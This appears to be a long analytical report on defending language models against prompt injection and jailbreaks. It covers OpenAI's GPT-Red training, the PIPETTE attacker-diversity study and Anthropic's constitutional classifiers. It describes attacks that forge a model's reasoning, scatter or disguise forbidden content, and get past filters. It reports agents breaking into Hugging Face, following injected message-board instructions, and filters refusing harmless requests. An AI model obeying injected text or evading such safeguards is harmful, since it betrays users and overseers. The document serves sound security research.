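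An attacker who can retry also has a better chance of success in the indirect tests than the 96.2% figure suggests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna is the cheapest version, so, as with Phi-3, a bigger model was not necessarily safer. Each rate is an average over all the queries GPT-Red sent to the model. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed against Sol 44% of the time. In practice, successes probably cluster in the weaker scenarios, which would lower that figure. OpenAI also ran the tests without the other safeguards in its products, which a real attacker would have to get past as well.

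OpenAI reports that resistance to an older set of known attacks, hidden in search results and the output of other tools, rose from 42% in GPT-5.1 to 57% in GPT-5.2, 70% in GPT-5.4 and 91% in GPT-5.6 Sol. Much else changed between these models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. The smaller self-play experiment is better evidence that this kind of training works, because it compared defenders that differed in the attacker they trained against.

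OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that its safety gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no over-refusal figures. The claim is plausible because the defender had to finish its task to earn a reward. If it is true, this training avoided the main drawback of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested on Gemini.

A fix can also weaken a model in ways that tests of injections and refusals don't cover. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, although such actions remained rare. No evidence links this change to the injection training. Testing for a link would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with GPT-Red's attacks and one without.

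### Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning

Reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 write private working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning lets OpenAI's models follow specific policies and better resist attempts to get round them. For example, an agent reading a suspicious email can use its notes to work out who is giving the instruction and whether to obey.

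An early version of GPT-Red learned to attack this process by writing injections that looked like the defender's own notes. The defender then treated the attacker's conclusion as one it had already reached. In The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo compares this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already checked it. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

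Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found the same attack in 2026 and describe prompt injection as "role confusion". On this view, the attack works like an email posing as a notice from the IT department, except that it impersonates the model itself. Their independent discovery also suggests that hiding a model's notes from users offers little protection against it.

Attackers can also exploit reasoning without forging notes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) used long stretches of harmless reasoning to get harmful requests past the safeguards of four leading models, with success rates of 94% to 100%.

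Reasoning only partly fits the pattern of a fix becoming a target, because developers adopted it mainly to make models more capable. A model without it might also fall for simpler tricks. The success rates for these attacks don't show whether reasoning makes a model safer overall, since that would require testing the same model with and without it. They do show that attackers can forge a safety check that is carried out in text. A permission rule in ordinary code doesn't have this problem because it doesn't take the model's reasoning as input.

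Training greatly reduced the weakness. Resistance to a stored set of these attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. In several of OpenAI's published examples, the older model follows the forged notes, while GPT-5.6 writes in its own notes that the text is an injection and returns to the user's task. The reasoning that the attackers had exploited thus became part of the defence again. However, the test did not include forged notes adapted to GPT-5.6.

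### The same attacker in training and testing

The main weakness in the evidence for GPT-5.6 is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the test. GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 only by sending queries. Nasr and colleagues want the attacker to move second, but here the defender was the last to train. A stricter test would have trained GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 before measuring its success.

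GPT-Red did not write the replayed human attacks, so they avoid this problem. But people wrote them in 2025 for older models, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the same people would do against GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red also had less training in attacks that use images, attacks that develop over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to have human testers cover the first two. The jailbreak results match this gap in training. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had, though OpenAI treats its results on that test as a rough guide. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that new versions released in August did no better than their predecessors either. The injection training brought no visible improvement against jailbreaks, though there is no sign that it made them easier.

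### GPT-6 and attacks from outside

OpenAI continued the same kind of training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79%, and resistance to direct ones reached 99.99%. This time OpenAI also reported an outside test of both models. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026, covering coding, software tool use and computer use. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

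Attack success rates fell clearly in both tests, but by very different amounts. Against GPT-Red, the rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while in Gray Swan's test it fell by a factor of about three. The tests count successes differently, but that doesn't explain the gap. Over 15 equal and independent tries, GPT-Red's rates would be 44% and 3%, still a fourteenfold fall. The most likely explanation is that training against GPT-Red protects best against GPT-Red, though the two tests also used different tasks. A developer with only the internal figures would have overestimated the progress.

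Gray Swan's figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because they come from a fixed set of attacks rather than adaptive ones. The tested version of Astra also had safeguards enabled, which may explain some of its advantage. Even so, newer attacks and repeated tries succeeded against GPT-5.6 in more than a quarter of the scenarios, although it had resisted every replayed attack from the 2025 competition.

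Another test in the same system card placed injected instructions on a simulated message board. OpenAI developed the test after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and communicated with one another along the way. In the test, an agent had a browsing task and no internet connection, but it could reach the board. The instructions already posted there told it to do things like reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of cases and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

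OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. But the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had resisted 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. It had learned to resist instructions in emails, files and web pages, but this resistance carried over poorly to a message board for agents.

OpenAI has since begun testing jailbreak resistance with attackers that were not used in training. Half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the attackers in the multi-turn tests were also held out. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test, and OpenAI takes this as evidence that the model can resist attacks beyond those used in training. The company did not report an equivalent test for prompt injections, where Gray Swan's results suggest such a test is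 most needed.

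## The PIPETTE experiment: more successful attacks, weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrained the same models on attacks from two different tools, and the tool with more successes usually left the model easier to hijack. The experiment directly tested an assumption behind OpenAI's work on GPT-Red, that a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender. The assumption is natural because every successful attack reveals a fault, and training on more faults should repair more of them.

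### Two attack tools and eight retrained agents

Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes injections. The model writes a group of candidates for one task. The software tries each on the target agent and gives it one point if the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. Training then makes the model more likely to write candidates like those that scored above the group's average. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) introduced the first tool, RL-Hammer. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second, which is designed for strong defences, against which nearly every early candidate fails. The tool gives the rare successes extra weight so that the model learns more from each.

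He and colleagues ran each tool against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B (Llama-8B). Each of the 560 training tasks paired a user's request with an action an attacker wanted. The researchers kept every injection that worked and retrained the original model on them in one of two ways. In imitation, the model learned to take the same steps with the injection present as it had taken without it. In reinforcement learning, it made its own attempts and earned a reward only if it finished the user's task without doing the attacker's. He and colleagues call the procedure purple teaming, though the attacking tool finishes before the defence begins.

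This produced eight agents, which the researchers tested on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections that forge the formatting of a conversation. TAP and Genetic are adaptive searches that make up to about 250 attempts per task. Genetic is the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, run here with much smaller models, and TAP works similarly but discards weak candidates early. For each agent, He and colleagues report the worst case, which is the success rate of the most successful attack.

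The researchers ran the searches only on the 40 tasks where simple fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, because running them on all 420 tasks in their larger set would have cost too much. The results therefore don't show how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

### Nineteen hijacked tasks against eleven

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found more successful attacks than RL-Hammer, but training on them produced a weaker defence. PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 4,282. The agent retrained by reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks had a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the agent retrained on RL-Hammer's. The table gives all four comparisons.

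| Model | Retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

Only the first gap is large. The others are one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. If the two sets of attacks were equally good for training, PISmith would still lose at least three of four comparisons 31% of the time. The Llama-8B results are also weak evidence about stronger attackers, because PISmith was barely stronger there, breaking 27.32% of the training tasks compared with 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

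Even 19 against 11 is uncertain. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.106

so the 95% range around the 20-point gap runs from about −1 to +41 points. Both agents faced the same tasks, though, which could make the evidence stronger. If the 11 tasks were all among the 19, then eight tasks got worse and none got better, and chance would produce so one-sided a result only once in 128 times. If the two lists had no tasks in common, the result would be unremarkable. Neither calculation allows for the luck of a single training run.

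He and colleagues claim only that an attacker's success in training does not guarantee a robust defender, and their data support that. PISmith broke twice as many tasks on Qwen3-4B, but this did not reliably improve the defender. The experiment doesn't establish the stronger claim that a more successful attacker harms the defence.

### One strategy in thousands of wordings

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse, in which a model trained for rewards settles on a narrow set of outputs. Suppose two of the 16 candidate injections in a group succeed, both by claiming that the user's task is already finished. Training makes that claim more common in the next group, where it earns more reward. Exploiting a different weakness earns no more reward than rewording the same claim. The defender may then train on thousands of injections but learn to resist only a few strategies.

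Both tools have safeguards against this, but they work on the text of the attacks. PISmith rewards unpredictable word choice and reduces that reward once enough attacks succeed, which is sensible for a tool that only needs to find something that breaks a defence. RL-Hammer tested a reward for differences in wording, but its attacking model earned the reward by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

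The problem is older than either tool. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which 78% of an automated red team's test cases contained the same word, despite a penalty meant to prevent collapse. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that earlier methods for encouraging variety still converged on a single category of harm. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained an attacker against one defender, so it trained GPT-Red against many.

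A single defender that keeps learning may not be enough. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a jailbreaking model and its target together for 12 rounds in each of three runs. The variety of attacks on the same request fell to 61–63% of its starting level, while the attacks' success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety first increased in two of the runs, so a short trial would have missed the decline. However, Tava measured distance between texts, so the figures don't show how many strategies disappeared.

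Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, counted techniques directly and found that a higher success rate can come with less variety. They gave one tool 529 attempts per scenario. When it kept refining a strong known injection, it broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques on their list. When it worked through the whole list, it broke only 42.9%, but with 31 techniques. They also cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique, so the general attacker had evidently neglected a technique that worked.

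### Measuring and rewarding new strategies

To check their explanation, He and colleagues had to count strategies rather than texts. They adapted a method from Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), whose *Adversarial Déjà Vu* found that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills.

First, a language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One description might be "presents the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list". A program turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then builds a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, chosen so that a few of them can be combined to approximate each list. When a new injection arrives, the program selects the most relevant entries, and another language model grades how fully they explain it. This explainability score is near 1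 for an old strategy in new words and near 0 for an unfamiliar one.

If a tool kept finding new strategies, a dictionary built from its attacks should get steadily better at explaining unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score on ChatInject's injections levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or gradually fell after the first 50 of 250 training steps.

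That drift is odd, because a growing collection can't lose a strategy it already contains. He and colleagues suggest that the repeated strategies crowd out the rare ones when the program builds the dictionary. If so, the score partly reflects how often a tool repeats strategies, not only which ones it has found. They also haven't checked the grading model against human judgement. The measurements are consistent with narrow coverage causing the weaker defence, but they don't prove it.

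PIPETTE, the system the researchers built in response, gives the attacking model an additional reward:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. A working injection with a score of 0.25 earns a bonus of 0.75 on top of the ordinary point for success, while one that the dictionary explains completely earns no bonus. A failed injection earns nothing, however original it is, so the model isn't rewarded for writing nonsense. Every 25 steps the program rebuilds the dictionary, adding strategies that it had explained poorly and keeping the old ones. Otherwise the attacker could keep earning the bonus by repeating one new strategy, or by returning to an old one after the dictionary had dropped it.

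Rewarding distance between texts is simpler but less reliable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such a reward improved attacks on unfamiliar tasks in one trial, but sometimes made training collapse. *CoFiBreak* (2026) cautions that two attacks can look far apart merely because they ask for different harmful things.

PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defence in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B, the worst-case attack success rate was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after imitation. On Llama-8B, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. PIPETTE also broke the most training tasks on both models (70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B), so a high attack success rate in training does not in itself imply a weak defence.

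The comparison isn't quite fair to the older tools. PIPETTE trained on 12 tasks per step and the others on four, which comes to 3,000 training sessions against 1,000 over 250 steps. Some of its advantage may come from training on more tasks rather than from the coverage reward.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team, compares training with and without a similar reward. The researchers trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it with ChatInject. With the reward, ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% against the first defender to 20% against the last, while without the reward it rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favour the reward, but the results for the final defenders in the two runs differ by only five points.

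### Agents that stop finishing their work

Retraining also damaged the agents' ordinary work. The table shows the share of 97 AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed with no attack present.

| Attacks used in training | Retraining | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement learning | 54.64% | 29.90% |
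| PISmith | Imitation | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| PISmith | Reinforcement learning | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| PIPETTE | Imitation | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| PIPETTE | Reinforcement learning | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE | PIPETTE's own method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

In the worst case, Llama-8B went from completing 39 tasks to 15. This makes imitation's low attack success rates less impressive, since an agent that can't finish the user's task may be no better at finishing the attacker's. He et al. suspect that agents trained by imitation learn to give up whenever something they read sounds like an order. Imitation also gives an agent no guidance once it strays from the recorded steps. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that ignores the injection but stops early gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't distinguish the two mistakes.

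PIPETTE's own method changes the training in two ways. It rewards the agent for writing out two checks before it acts: whether the text it has just read tries to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also scores the agent's output piece by piece. The training software knows where the injection is, so it can ask how likely the model would have been to write each word under two opposite hints:

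word score = log (probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to follow it)

A word with a probability of 60% under the first hint and 20% under the second gets a positive score, and the reverse gets a negative one. Useful steps can therefore get positive scores even when the attempt as a whole fails.

The agents trained this way completed three more tasks than the undefended model on Qwen3-4B and one more on Llama-8B. Differences this small are best read as no loss rather than a gain. Two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, each completed one task fewer.

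In a further test on Qwen3-4B that separated the parts of the method, ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks alone cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.19% to 3.57%. The written checks lowered it to 2.38% and the word scores to 1.43%. Most of the security gain therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning, while the new defensive method improved usefulness more than security. With the checks, the share of users' tasks completed under attack rose from 45.48% to 56.90%.

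### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the finished agents

The next table compares the complete system with earlier defences that also rely on training. The fixed-attack column averages the results of five attacks, each run on 420 AgentDojo tasks. The searches used the 40 weak spots.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks | TAP | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 13.48% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
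| Llama-8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.81% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.71% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's original training | 47.29% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE and SecOPD performed almost equally against fixed attacks, but Genetic hijacked two tasks under PIPETTE and 12 under SecOPD. With PIPETTE, however, the agent on this model completed 87.5% to 90% of users' tasks during the searches, down from 97.5% with no defence.

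PIPETTE also compares well with defences added around a model. Fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded an average of 0.48% of the time against PIPETTE and 1.71% against CaMeL, which plans its actions before reading any email. Under those attacks, the agent completed 57.86% of users' tasks with PIPETTE and 37.05% with CaMeL. PromptGuard let through fewer ChatInject injections than PIPETTE, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of users' tasks.

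The adaptive results deserve less confidence because the model writing the injections had only 4 billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues' search used Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly always beat Meta SecAlign on a larger model, while the version here succeeded only 12.5% of the time against Llama-8B. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the small attacker is clearly much weaker than a determined one. He and colleagues expect that a larger budget might achieve more. They also didn't run these searches on the complete system with Qwen3-4B, the model behind their central result.

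The researchers also did not tell the attacking model how PIPETTE works. This matters because an attacker who knew about the two safety checks could try to supply convincing answers to them. The agent carries out these checks in writing, and GPT-Red had already learned to forge a model's reasoning.

### A narrow fix, with hints of something worse

Training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks produced a fix that was too narrow. The study doesn't show that the fix opened a new weakness. The two agents retrained by reinforcement learning had worst-case rates of 25.0% and 27.5%, higher than the 17.5% of test tasks on which Genetic hijacked the undefended Llama-8B. But those worst cases may come from ChatInject, which succeeded against the undefended model on 30.48% of the larger set of tasks.

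The complete system passed a better test for displacement than Google's eight defences did, because the fixed attacks often failed against the undefended models, leaving room for their success rates to rise. Across 20 combinations of model and fixed attack on AgentDojo, success rose in only one, from 0 to 1 of 420 tasks. However, these attacks were all prompt injections, and the study includes no jailbreaks. PIPETTE trains an agent to judge every action by the user's request, which doesn't protect against a malicious user.

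The experiment also covers just one round of attack and repair. He et al. acknowledge that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. A second round may be hard to start, since an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from.

Their earlier paper contains a hint of displacement. When He and colleagues added RL-Hammer's attacks to a training set of fixed attacks, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks against Qwen3-4B fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But success rose from 25.7% to 30.7% for one family of attacks, which the average alone doesn't show. The added training attacks had clustered around two templates. The increase amounts to about 21 tasks in 420, so it could be chance.

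Damianakis and Psounis cite a clearer case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that users pasted into the conversation.

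## Anthropic's input and output filters: rebuilt after each round of attacks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put much of its defence against jailbreaks outside the model, partly because retraining had worked poorly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that training a model on attacks that had succeeded against it did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as computer code instead of ordinary text. They instead built guard classifiers, which block text without changing the model. Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers several times, usually after somebody got past them.

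The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Anthropic began with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur would need correct help at many steps and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that gets only one answer is of little use. In their example, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. An attacker who can retry failed steps would do much better, so the example overstates the protection.

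### From written rules to a filter

Training the classifiers starts with a list of plain-English rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules describe what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that was never trained to refuse then writes thousands of requests and answers of both kinds. Programs translate them, paraphrase them, or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic trains the classifiers, which are also language models, on all of this text and a set of harmless material. Without the rules on what to allow, the classifiers block far too much.

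In the first design, an input classifier read the user's prompt before Claude answered. An output classifier read the answer as Claude wrote it and updated a harm score after every token (a word or piece of a word). If the score passed a threshold, the software cut the answer off. The classifier had to score the answer during writing because users see the text as it appears, so a check at the end would come after they had seen any harmful content.

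The output classifier received only Claude's answer, so a user might evade it by arranging a code with Claude that made the answer look harmless. Sharma and colleagues knew this and trained the input classifier to block such arrangements.

### A bug bounty against a very strict prototype

Anthropic recruited its first large group of attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. The attackers knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten forbidden questions.

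They sent in 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report did so for more than five.

The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks that much should be hard to get past. The bounty therefore showed that strong protection was possible, but did not show that it was possible with a refusal rate users would accept.

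Many of the best-scoring reports seem to have exploited the grading rather than bypassed the filters. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the points on the grader's list. One report did look like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error introduced with the defense. The software around the classifiers let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the output.

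To see what each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts. The model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%, and normal safety training lowered that only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because the attackers had already distorted their questions to get them past the filters, often so much that even a model without safety training answered poorly.

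The developers then made the system less strict and reduced the computation it needed. They built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, extended the list of harmless subjects and reset the thresholds. Automatically generated jailbreaks, including types left out of training, succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for normal traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

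Those figures are for a version that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. That is far below 44%, but more than four times the usually quoted figure.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic next gave the public a week to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, 339 people got past at least one question. They spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four entrants got past all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

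The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones, none of which was new. The automated tests had included ciphers and attacks written specifically to get round classifiers, and 4.4% of attempts in those tests had succeeded. That average did not measure whether somebody who spent a week trying would find one method that worked on everything.

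Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Entrants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and update the classifiers when it found a hole. The point about the grader holds for amateurs, but a trained chemist could judge many answers by reading them. The point about updates matters more, and Anthropic soon had reason to update its classifiers.

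### Why the filters now read both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further testing found in the separate input and output filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden question in harmless pieces through a long text, such as a computer program, and has the model put it together. The question therefore reaches the input classifier only in fragments. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. The output classifier then receives something like a recipe, with nothing to show what the words stand for.

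Each filter lacked the information that the other had. Anthropic had tried to make up for this by training the input classifier to spot coded arrangements, but the classifier then had to predict from the prompt alone what the answer would look like.

Disguising an attack does make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This did little to reassure them, because the large difference between the two suggests that somebody may well find a third attack that hardly reduces accuracy.

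Their repair was an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then rechecks the growing answer together with the prompt. Because it reads both, the term "food flavourings" no longer hides the content well. The developers needed no special training method, since their existing input classifier did this job well. But that classifier was larger than the old output classifier and now had to read every answer too, so the system cost 50% more to run.

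Anthropic reduced the computation its filters needed by screening in two stages. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed roughly the most suspicious tenth to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, so the small classifier can be oversensitive.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that computes a harm score from the numbers Claude produces internally as it reads and writes. Since Claude produces those numbers anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

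final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. A probe needs careful training because its developers know only whether a whole exchange was harmful, not where the harm began. A dangerous answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop an answer.

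The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Normal traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
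| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly needs much less computing than the 2025 version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figure at about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the drop is only about a third when measured against the separate filters in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

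The gain in security is less certain, because so few attacks succeeded. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate filters, a result at least this good would occur about one time in four. The three newer systems together had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap that favourable between 4% and 5% of the time. Even that estimate depends on treating every attempt as independent, although a few skilled people made many of them.

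Other differences between the tests probably worked against the newer systems. For the last two, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the grading guides. I would expect both changes to produce more jailbreaks.

 Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either of those systems.

Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, though it affects how far a clean bounty result can be trusted. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believed to be the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack requires only feedback on whether the system blocks each input. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box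 LLMs*, the paper on it, reports that the attack is hard to stop in any single exchange but that developing it triggers many flags. Monitoring accounts over time is therefore more likely to stop it than classifying each exchange separately.

### Tightening and loosening the filters on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers also covered cyberattacks, and Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, as the company calls it, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that would have done little damage. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm, cites early Anthropic data showing that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

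Before Fable 5's release, the US government, UK AISI and others attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone.

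According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by June 30, 18 days after the order, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The post gives no figure for variants of the technique, so it doesn't show whether the fix was too narrow. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, but gives no figure for the increase.

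People disagree about whether there was much to repair. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read the government's report at Anthropic's request and says she received no payment. She says Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the results into tests of the fixes by hand. Defenders do this every day, and she argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

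Anthropic found that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's only demonstration of an exploit. On that evidence, the new classifier prevented very little harm and blocked programmers' requests, though it did get the export controls lifted.

In biology, Anthropic instead loosened its filters. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier over several weeks cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. People can now ask about their lab results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

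Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous material, but it publishes no attack success rates from before and after the change. Loosening a filter can reopen a hole that an earlier version had closed, much as Apple's developers reopened one in WebKit.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest layer, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation as soon as it has replied. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other checks had missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

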